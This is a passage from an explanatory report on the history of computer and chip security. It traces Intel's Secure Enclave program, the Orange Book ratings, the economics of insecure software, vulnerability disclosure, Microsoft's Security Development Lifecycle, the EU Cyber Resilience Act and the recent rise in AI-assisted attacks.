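The government is also paying to restore a trusted source of the newest chips. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) reports that Congress set aside $3.5 billion of its $39 billion in chip factory subsidies for Secure Enclave, a program to supply leading-edge chips to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Intel was awarded up to $3 billion for this work in September 2024. A separate Pentagon program had been paying Intel since 2021 to help defense contractors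 make prototypes. In mid-2026 Intel announced that it had completed that program, with early defense prototypes tested on its newest process, 18A. Secure Enclave is meant to take such designs into volume production.

In August 2025 the government agreed to convert much of its support for Intel into $8.9 billion of the company's stock, using $5.7 billion in unpaid subsidies and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program, which Intel still had to deliver. The Secure Enclave shares stay in escrow until the government pays Intel for its work. Intel (2026) reported that it had released 13 million of these shares in the first half of the year and that 143 million remained on June 27, so the government had probably not yet paid most of the Secure Enclave money.

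The agreement also gives the government some protection against a repeat of the IBM sale. If Intel's share of its own foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy up to 241 million Intel shares at $20 each. That would be a very low price, since Intel valued its obligation on the 143 million escrowed shares at $15.6 billion, or about $109 a share. The government would not gain this right if Intel kept its factories but stopped developing new generations of chips, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018. That is a real possibility, since the foundry business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in that quarter alone.

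Independent evidence about the program's progress is scarce. GAO left Secure Enclave out of its August 2026 review of the subsidies, and most public information comes from Intel. *Head of Intel's US Government Business Leaves After Less Than A Year* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel lost the head of its government subsidiary in November, for the second time since its current chief executive took over in 2025.

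### Whether the Pentagon could have acted sooner

GAO blamed the Pentagon for the trouble caused by IBM's sale. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, had raised the supply of advanced chips as an urgent issue in 2005, but the department kept relying on one leading-edge supplier without settling on an alternative. The department's later record supports the criticism. In 2016 Congress told the Defense Secretary to produce a strategy for trusted electronics by September 2019, but the department didn't issue the instruction implementing part of that law until June 2025.

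Some of the advice was reassuring. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports that in 2006 a joint task force of the same board and its British counterpart expected American chip manufacturing to remain strong enough to meet defense needs for another 10 to 20 years. The task force did not foresee how heavily other countries would subsidize their factories. The American share of world capacity fell from 16 percent in 2007 to 10 percent in 2022, and by then the United States had none of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometers.

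The Pentagon's best defense is that it buys too few chips to have much influence on the market, a point GAO accepted. The National Academies committee argues that a foundry can't stay at the leading edge if it exists mainly to serve the military, because only commercial volume can pay for the next generation of equipment. It concludes that the Pentagon will have to give up some of its traditional security controls to get the best chips. As long as foreign companies lead, the committee sees no way to have both full control and the most advanced technology in the same chip.

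The Pentagon probably couldn't have stopped IBM from leaving the business or kept GlobalFoundries in the race below 12 nanometers, but it could have prepared for both. A small buyer can develop methods for checking chips from ordinary commercial factories for far less than the cost of a factory. Yet the Pentagon didn't begin its program to show that it could get advanced chips without a closed, secure plant until 2020. It could also have tried to reserve production capacity. The National Academies committee notes that Qualcomm, a chip designer, helped pay for an expansion at GlobalFoundries, and sees no fundamental reason why the Pentagon couldn't make a similar deal. Military orders alone would give it little bargaining power, so such a deal would need public investment on a scale that Congress did not approve until 2022.

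The committee also warns that countries relying on a single national champion have often ended up with uncompetitive products. It wants several foundries in the United States or allied countries to compete for defense work, and it recommends encouraging Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung to make advanced chips in the United States. Blessing thinks the Pentagon is still unprepared for decisions that Intel may make for commercial reasons, and wants defense programs to plan now for the possibility that Intel drops the 18A process.

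## Government security ratings for commercial computers

Until the late 1960s, defense agencies ran classified work in batches, one job after another, on computers in locked vaults. Then Pentagon commands began to share computers, which had to keep users out of each other's files. The Pentagon also needed these computers, like its chips, to work and to be free of tampering.

In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner describes what changed when many people could use one machine at once from remote terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle both kinds of mission on the same computers and give people without security clearances access to them. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances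 to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

Without a computer that could reliably keep users out of files above their clearance, a command had two expensive options. It could buy separate computers for each level of secrecy, or it could investigate every user and clear them all for the most secret file on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that solving this problem might cut the cost of running Air Force computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

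### The Ware and Anderson reports

In February 1970 a Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation gave the Pentagon *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, usually called the Ware report. The report distinguishes closed systems from open ones. In a closed system every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal over protected lines, and the task force thought existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. An open system also serves uncleared people at unguarded terminals. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure one, partly because nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors.

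The report predicted that the average commercial system would lack the security the military needed, because suppliers had not built security controls into their operating systems, the programs that run a computer and share its resources among users. The Pentagon classified the report as Confidential, and it circulated only within the national security community.

Anderson's panel, which Air Force Major Roger Schell commissioned and on which Lipner served, explained that commercial systems fell short because their designers had planned for accidents rather than attacks. The designers thought it unrealistic that a business customer would try to take over the machine. The panel proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user was allowed to do. The checking mechanism had to be tamper-proof,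 check every request, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system met none of the three requirements for a reference monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that needed to read or write data had to call the operating system, which did most of its work with that restriction switched off. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. Testers had also broken into it several times.

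### From contracts to ratings

The panel assumed that the government would finish the research, write specifications and invite suppliers to bid. Looking back, Lipner is surprised that the panel said so little about an industry that designed its products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many.

The Air Force began work on a secure version of Multics, a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold. The design put the reference monitor in a small core of software called a security kernel. The project ended in 1976 when it lost its funding. Some senior Air Force officials had never supported it, because they believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. By the late 1970s DARPA was paying for at least four other secure systems, but research contractors were developing them, and nobody had worked out how to get the results into commercial products.

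Stephen Walker, who had managed DARPA's computer security research, moved to the Defense Secretary's office in 1978 and pushed through a different approach, in which the department would publish criteria and rate the products that companies developed for the general market. The NSA usually wrote a contract, cleared the company's staff and dictated the design. Lipner could not establish exactly how Walker arrived at his approach, but Walker told MacKenzie and Pottinger that he wanted companies to treat security as "part of their normal product".

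Computer companies disliked ratings less than they disliked government specifications, but the ratings would matter only if enough customers asked for them.

Walker first proposed an autonomous computer security office inside the NSA. When that plan failed, he suggested putting the rating center in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount a meeting in August 1980 at which the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to prevent this. Inman then offered to support a center inside the NSA, as Walker had first proposed, a compromise he had already settled privately with Walker's boss. Walker insisted that the center not operate with the agency's usual secrecy, and Inman agreed. It began work in 1981 with Schell as its deputy director.

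### Labels and clearances

Most people who use a shared computer know discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may open it. The armed forces also needed mandatory access control, in which the system compares the file's label with the user's clearance and applies fixed rules that the owner can't override.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, worked out the standard version of these rules for the Air Force in the 1970s. Nobody may read a file above their clearance ("no read up"), and a program that can read files at one level may not write to files at a lower level ("no write down").

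Suppose an airlift command keeps three files on one machine. A planner has Top Secret clearance, a dispatcher has Secret clearance, and a clerk has none. Each works at the highest level their clearance allows.

| User | Unclassified price list | Secret flight schedule | Top Secret mission plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (Top Secret) | read | read | read and write |
| Dispatcher (Secret) | read | read and write | write only |
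| Clerk (no clearance) | read and write | write only | write only |

The "write only" entries let the clerk add information to the mission plan without seeing the plan. Information can move up to a more secret level but not down.

With discretionary control alone, nothing in the system would stop the planner from letting the dispatcher read the mission plan. A dishonest dispatcher could also get the plan without asking, by writing a useful program for sorting schedules and hiding a few extra instructions in it. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. When the planner runs it, it has the planner's permissions, so it can copy the mission plan into a file that the dispatcher may read. Under mandatory control, the program can still read the plan, but it can't write to a file labeled below Secret.

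The rules can't stop every leak. Shared computers usually prevent one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse running for the planner could therefore signal to the clerk's program by opening or not opening an unclassified file, passing on secret information one bit at a time. Designers found they could slow down such covert channels but not eliminate them.

### The Orange Book classes

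The center published its criteria, the Orange Book, in August 1983. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, the Defense Department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The criteria require both security features, such as labels and logins, and assurance that those features work (Department of Defense, 1985). Even when a machine had a good rating, officials had to approve each installation before it could hold classified data.

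The table draws on the class summaries reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). The right-hand column gives examples from a 1982 draft of the criteria and a speech Schell gave that year, both of which Lipner describes.

| Class | What a product needed | Example expected in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to earn a higher class | None |
| C1 | Discretionary control, so that users could protect their files | Most mature commercial operating systems, such as Unix |
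| C2 | Finer discretionary control, individual logins and a log of security events | RACF and other add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | A modified version of GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory control over the whole system, a formal security policy and attention to covert channels | Multics as the Data Services Center used it |
| B3 | A reference monitor that met Anderson's three requirements | The unfinished version of Multics with a security kernel |
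| A1 | The same features as B3, with mathematical verification of the design | Several research systems, including Honeywell's SCOMP |

The drafts also had a class A2, which would have required mathematical proof that the program code was correct, but the tools were not ready for that. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a project in which specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day, at a time when fewer than 200 people could do such work. A security kernel that Digital Equipment built in the 1980s contained almost 50,000 executable statements. At six a day, one specialist would have needed more than 8,000 working days to verify it.

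The center's staff expected companies to submit their existing products for C2 and then add labels to reach B1, which the staff called "training wheels" for mandatory control. After that, companies would build new systems for B2 and above. The staff assumed that customers, including private businesses, would buy them.

### IBM's surprise

RACF was an add-on to IBM's MVS operating system that controlled who could open which files. IBM had good reason to expect a C2 rating, since both the 1982 draft and Schell's speech had named RACF as a candidate. But when the center announced its first results in 1984, RACF received only a C1.

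The reason isn't in the records that Lipner consulted, but discussions at the time centered on a problem called object reuse. When someone deletes a file, a computer may mark the space as free without erasing the contents, so the next user to receive that space could read them. C2 products had to prevent this, and IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the computer too much. ACF2, a competing product, included the protection and earned C2 at about the same time.

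The Ware report had dealt with the same objection 14 years earlier. The task force wanted systems to clear storage before giving it to another program, but admitted this would burden machines with a lot of disk space. It suggested instead tracking how much each program had written and letting it read only that much. Lipner thinks IBM should have seen the difficulty from reading the Orange Book.

Other disputes were harder to foresee. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together on Air Force and DARPA projects for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people did the evaluations. The writers had also cut examples of real systems from later drafts, so the evaluators had no agreed models to compare products with. For example, a C2 product had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs, but evaluators and companies disagreed about whether these included the channels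 that running programs used to exchange messages.

They argued over such questions in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that a company could hardly design a product to meet.

Companies and evaluators also disagreed over documentation. The Orange Book required little design documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s the evaluators were insisting on more, saying they couldn't understand the products without it. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to their own programmers. The evaluators had reason to ask, since commercial documentation was often incomplete or out of date, but a company that wanted only a modest rating had not expected to pay for a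 detailed account of its whole system.

### The record

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had earned B2 or higher. A secure network product had also reached B2. Three products had earned B1, and the center had completed 12 evaluations at C2, some for successive versions of the same product.

Digital Equipment came close to adding another high-security system. It conceived its security kernel in 1981, had a working prototype in 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. Its builders were confident it could earn an A1 rating. But the computers it was meant for were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer ones. The kernel also did not support Ethernet, a standard way of linking computers in a network, and customers had largely moved from shared machines to individual workstations.

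Lipner, the manager responsible, canceled the product in 1990 because he did not expect enough sales. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to Walker's new consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

Honeywell brought a high-security product to market, but it sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, and Honeywell settled for B3.

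The center then set a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from 4 in 1990 to 17 in 1994, two years after the target date, then fell to 3 in 1998. Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table for 1984 to 1998, 33 were at C1 or C2, 28 at B1 and only 15 at B2 or higher. The figures overstate the number of secure operating systems because they include repeat evaluations, databases and network components.

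The policy succeeded partly because most companies submitted their standard operating systems for C2, so a government buyer could hardly find one that had not gone through the process. A C2 rating didn't always cover the way people used the product. In 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a stand-alone machine with the floppy drives disabled.

### Why the higher classes stayed nearly empty

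Government demand was smaller than the center and the companies had expected. Agencies asked for strong security in their requests for bids, then waived or weakened the requirements. The government also reduced the market by restricting exports of B3 and A1 operating systems. Digital expected those rules to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies.

Private businesses did not make up the difference. Few of them sort their staff and files into levels of secrecy. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) points out that a vendor that added protection against unauthorized changes got no credit for it, because ratings rewarded only the features on the center's list.

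Mandatory control was also hard to apply in practice. A program that manages printing must read files at every level and send them to different printers, so strictly enforcing "no write down" would stop it from working. Designers had to exempt such "trusted" programs from the rule, and evaluators had to check each one.

In the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a secure email system that followed the Bell–LaPadula rules proved almost unusable. Email users constantly move between levels, for example when they read a Secret message and then answer an unclassified one. Informal reports suggest that mandatory control worked better at the Air Force Data Services Center, where people's roles were more fixed. Lipner thinks that recognizing these limits probably helped persuade the National Computer Security Center to shift its attention to the C2 rating.

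Evaluation was also slow. The center examined finished products, so a company had to wait before it could sell a rated version. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, earned A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. When the National Research Council's committee wrote its report, the center had not evaluated network software as part of any computer it had rated. Connecting a rated computer to a network formally voided its evaluation. The National Academy Press edition lists Ware and Walker among the committee's members, so this criticism came partly from people who had helped create the system.

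Evaluations multiplied once companies sought C2, a rating that standard products could earn and agencies had to require, even though the same center ran the process that companies had complained about for years. So slow and adversarial evaluation can't by itself explain the shortage of high-security systems, although evaluations at the top classes were much more demanding.

Weak demand was probably the most important cause. Digital, IBM and Honeywell had all shown that they could build such systems, but retreated because too few people wanted to buy them. Demand depended on the products as well as on how much the government cared about security. Customers who found mandatory control awkward, or who wanted current hardware and a network connection, had good reasons to buy something else.

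### Lipner, MacKenzie and Pottinger, and Schell

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's drawbacks appear to outweigh its benefits. He credits it with making companies more aware of security, but he thinks it diverted researchers, and to some extent companies, into mandatory controls, formal models and excessive documentation that did little good.

He served on Anderson's panel, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, canceled Digital's kernel, and later led work on secure software development at Microsoft. He also published a paper on commercial uses of mandatory control in 1982, so he is partly judging his own earlier hopes. But a finding that the market was hopeless also supports his decision to cancel one of the few products that might have earned A1.

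MacKenzie and Pottinger, writing as historians, describe how a field that had once agreed on its main problem fragmented. In the early 1980s specialists were trying to secure one large shared machine, and most of them accepted Bell and LaPadula's definition of security. A decade later they faced networks, and no single approach had replaced the old one. In their account, the center's criteria were a reasonable answer to a problem that had lost much of its importance by the time products were ready.

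The two historians also report Walker's complaint that the center held back its own technology by making researchers convert their verification tools to run on Multics while everyone else was moving to stand-alone computers, and then restricting who could use the tools.

Schell argued for security kernels on the grounds that testing could never show a system to be safe. A system might survive an attack only because the testers lacked skill or imagination. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that he had seen people spend millions of dollars on securing systems by informal means "to no real avail". With a kernel, an evaluator could check one mechanism against a mathematical model without thinking of every possible attack. In 1979 he told an Air Force audience that such a design was "penetration-proof".

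Schell's claim was too strong. Covert channels and trusted programs fell outside the simple rules, and real kernels grew much larger than the early demonstration version, which had about 1,000 instructions. When outside researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better than others. This does not refute his main argument, because most of the evaluated products were ordinary operating systems without a security kernel, which he would have expected to fail. The few systems built the way he wanted had too few users to show how they would have held up under the same scrutiny.

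### What lasted, and the Common Criteria

The features required for C2 are now common. People log in as individuals and decide who may open their files, and systems can record security events. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added these features without the Orange Book. Many probably would have, since businesses were already buying RACF and ACF2 before it appeared. The ratings gave the features a common definition and penalized vendors for leaving one out, as happened to IBM.

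Mandatory control survived in a much smaller market. In 2014 BAE Systems still sold a descendant of SCOMP, and versions of the Solaris and Linux operating systems included mandatory controls, but Lipner did not think many people used them outside specialized national security work.

An international scheme replaced the American ratings. The American center evaluated only products from American companies, so other countries set up their own programs. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria in 1990 that rated features and assurance separately. British critics had objected that the Orange Book did not accommodate simple products whose few functions worked with great certainty. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then had to have their products evaluated twice. In 1999, governments agreed on a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. By about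 2014, 17 countries were conducting evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

The early Common Criteria evaluations were much like the old ones, with extensive documents and frequent rulings on what the requirements meant. By 2005 some of the national bodies that ran them doubted they were effective, and the members eventually decided that examining products in detail brought no benefit. They moved to short lists of specific features, with tests to check that each one worked.

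In March 2014 the center's U.S. successor announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It would test only certain functions and rely on the companies' own security programs for the rest of the system.

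## Software security after government ratings lost influence

The Orange Book ratings never gained much influence over private buyers. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) attributes this partly to expensive testing and the small number of laboratories. But businesses lost money to break-ins, so one might have expected them to pay for secure software even without a government certificate.

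### Why the market undersupplied security

The best-known explanation comes from Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist unconnected with the 1972 Air Force panel, argued that insecurity is caused at least as much by bad incentives as by weak technology.

Buyers can't see how secure a program is. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price drops to $1,000. Software buyers can compare features and prices, but a company that spends a year removing flaws can't easily prove it to them, and a careless rival can make the same claims.

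Much of the harm from insecure software falls on people who did not buy it. In early 2000, attackers took over poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian said that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop them from being used against Amazon.

Companies also profit from being early to market. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing, and switching is expensive for customers. Such markets tend to produce one dominant company, so a rival that spends an extra year on security may find few customers left. An operating system also has to attract programmers, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 therefore had little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges,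 which made the controls irrelevant. Anderson considers the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such a market.

Taken literally, the used-car example overstates the problem, because large customers buy from the same company for years and learn from its failures. The pressure to release products early also eases once a company has won its market and has a reputation to protect, as Microsoft had by the late 1990s.

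### The Internet opens to business

The Internet made these incentives more harmful by letting strangers reach insecure machines. DARPA had built its predecessor, the ARPANET, for universities and contractors that needed permission to connect. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation paid for a national backbone for research and education and barred most commercial traffic from it. Congress loosened that rule in 1992, and in April 1995 the foundation retired the backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers.

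The Internet's basic protocols did not check who was sending a message. A packet of data carried a return address that the sender filled in, and an email carried whatever name the sender typed. In 1988, David Clark, one of the Internet's chief designers, published a list of the project's goals. It ranked survival after the loss of part of the network high and did not include authentication.

The early network instead restricted access by requiring each site to have a sponsor to join. Commercial operation removed this restriction without replacing it. The restriction had already failed once, in November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers.

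### Public disclosure and routine patching

DARPA responded to the Morris worm by funding a center at Carnegie Mellon University, known as CERT, to collect reports of attacks and flaws. CERT told the vendor about a flaw and generally kept the details private until a fix was ready. Many researchers thought this let companies ignore the flaws, and in 1993 some of them began posting flaws on a public mailing list called Bugtraq.

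In 1996 a hacker who called himself Aleph One published a guide to exploiting a programming mistake that Morris had also used. The mistake is to set aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, such as a name, and copy the input in without checking its length. Input that is too long overwrites neighboring memory, which holds the address of the instruction the program should run next. An attacker can choose the extra characters so that they replace that address with the address of the attacker's own code.

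Researchers and companies gradually settled on a compromise in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team has allowed 90 days since 2014. By July 2026 governments were promoting such arrangements. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison 2026) describes advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defense, with the NSA and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands.

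Disclosure replaced part of the government evaluator's job. Outsiders looked for flaws in finished products, and the threat of publication put pressure on companies that the market had not. Companies couldn't choose these outsiders, whereas under the Common Criteria vendors paid the evaluation laboratories and, Anderson writes, shopped around for the most lenient one.

Patches became routine, and in October 2003 Microsoft began releasing them monthly. But a patch protects only the people who install it. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 machines in less than a day through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier.

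Anderson also showed why finding and fixing bugs one at a time favors the attacker. Suppose a version of Windows has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to hit any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours should find 10,000, which is only 1 percent of the total, so the defender has almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, an arithmetical slip that understates his case.)

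Anderson saw two possible solutions. A single change, such as a better compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Or designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, as Schell had wanted to do with security kernels. Anderson thought the second was unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and the platform less attractive to developers.

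### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

After the Code Red and Nimda worms, the consulting firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look into replacing Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees that when they had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security". Microsoft halted new work on Windows for about two months, trained some 8,500 people and had them look for flaws. Lipner, who had canceled Digital's security kernel in 1990, helped turn the exercise into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of permanent rules that Microsoft made mandatory for most of its products in 2004.

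Suppose a team is adding a feature that opens image files. The engineers must have had recent security training, and at the start the team sets a "bug bar", the severity above which it will not ship a known flaw. During design, the team diagrams how data moves through the feature and asks what an attacker could do at each point where data enters from outside. Microsoft calls this threat modeling. Because an image may come from a stranger, the team might give the code that reads it very limited privileges, or turn the feature off by default.

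Programmers then write the code with approved compilers, avoid a list of banned functions, such as old copying routines that don't check length, and run tools that scan for known mistakes. Testers look for crashes by feeding the feature large numbers of deliberately malformed images, a technique called fuzzing. Before release, security specialists check the product against the bug bar. If it falls short, the team must fix the problem or get a senior manager to accept the risk. The team also needs a plan for handling flaws reported later.

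Microsoft's lifecycle and the Pentagon's list of qualified chip manufacturers are both based on assessing how a company works instead of inspecting each finished product. The Pentagon sent its own auditors, but Microsoft assessed itself, much as AI companies do under their own safety rules.

The best-known measurements also came from Microsoft. Jeff Jones, a security manager there, counted the vulnerabilities that became public in the first year after each Windows release. Windows XP, which came out before the program, had 119. Windows Vista, the first desktop version built entirely under the lifecycle, had 66, or 45 percent fewer. In their first three years, the database SQL Server 2000 had 34 and SQL Server 2005 had 3.

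These counts depend on how hard people look for flaws. Vista sold slowly, so it was a less attractive target than XP, but far more researchers were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2001, so the comparison could be biased in either direction. The SQL Server difference is too large to be explained by luck alone, though the lifecycle was not the only thing that changed between versions.

The lifecycle did less to reduce the underlying types of mistake. In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft engineer, reported that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year came from memory-safety errors, the family that includes Aleph One's overflow, and that the share had barely changed in over a decade. Google lowered the share in Android by writing most new code in languages that prevent such errors, the kind of change Anderson had hoped a compiler might make. Memory-safety errors fell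 from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though most of the old code stayed in place.

A company's own security program can also weaken without any announcement. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle was still official policy at the time. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

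### Secure by Design

CISA started its Secure by Design campaign in 2023 to move the burden of security from customers to software makers. In 2024 it asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge, with no penalties, to show progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing default passwords and common types of flaws. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reports that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the campaign, helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign.

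Zabierek and Lord left CISA in 2025. That December, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (CISA, 2025) still listed Secure by Design among the agency's initiatives, but CISA had lost many of its staff. It was still recovering from those cuts in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*).

CISA's data show that the common mistakes have changed little. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) summarizes a review that the agency published in August. In CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, 41.5 percent of entries belong to types that have appeared on an annual list of the 25 worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have met MITRE's 2007 description of "unforgivable" flaws, meaning well-documented mistakes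 that are trivial to exploit.

Help Net Security judges that the voluntary pledges have underdelivered, but notes that the review doesn't explain why. The 41.5 percent figure isn't enough to show whether the pledges worked, because the catalog includes old products and doesn't compare companies that signed with those that didn't. Anderson's argument may explain why the pledges would underdeliver. A signatory pays to rewrite old code, which can take years, but customers can't easily tell whether it has done so.

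On November 9, 2026 the two former leaders started a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, to keep up the pressure. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) say that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety and that software makers should bear responsibility. The institute plans to measure the state of software security, which would help with Anderson's first problem if buyers paid attention to the results.

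### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of the same demands compulsory. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, except products with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Manufacturers must design for security, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Companies that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

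The Act entered into force in December 2024, and the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets later dates for its provisions to apply. The rules for the bodies that will assess products have applied since June 11, 2026, and the duty to report flaws has applied since September 11, 2026. The security requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe security incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

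### AI-assisted attacks and known weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. On November 24, the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but their AI tools searched more thoroughly than people, worked faster and cost little to run.

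This fits Anderson's view that a lack of knowledge was never the main problem. But the statement covers only attacks the agency knew about, and the agency described the tools as noisy and easy to detect. Quieter attacks would be less likely to show up. On December 1 the NCSC followed with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test had no planted flaw, and the NCSC now advises organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

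Zabierek and Lord accept such advice but object that it asks customers to work ever harder to deal with defects they didn't create. The workload is growing. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the project behind Linux's core software had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In September CISA ended its weekly roundups of new flaws so that it could help companies decide which to fix first (Geller (2026), *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

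Anderson's arithmetic suggests that AI bug-finding could eventually favor defenders. If AI multiplied testing a thousandfold on both sides, his defender would find all but about 45 of the million bugs, while the attacker would find about a thousand, nearly all of which the defender would also know. The model assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that fixes create no new ones. It also leaves out the time between finding a flaw and getting every customer to install the fix, when an attacker with a fast AI tool has the advantage.

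### Whether law does what purchasing could not

Anderson's best evidence that liability affects security comes from bank fraud. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

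Liability is harder to assign for software. A bank ran the whole system and could count the missing money, whereas a break-in at a hospital may involve a flaw in one company's program, another company's faulty settings, and a patch the hospital never installed. Software licenses also usually disclaim liability. In 2023 the White House proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress has not passed such a law. An EU directive goes further by treating software as a product and making manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms to individuals, including injury and the loss of personal data. Member states must apply it to products sold after December 9, 2026, so no court has tested it yet.

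From 2022 the White House again tried to use federal purchasing to improve security, requiring companies that sold software to agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it withdrew the government-wide requirement and left the decision to each agency. CISA also urges private buyers to make security a condition of their contracts, but small businesses, unlike large banks, can't do that.

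Regulation clearly reaches further than government purchasing. A government buyer can withhold only its own orders, but the EU can bar a product from its whole market, including customers who would never ask about security. The EU also doesn't have to prove who caused a particular loss. A few weeks of mandatory reporting show that it can impose a duty on every seller, which American purchasing never did, but they don't yet show whether products have fewer flaws.

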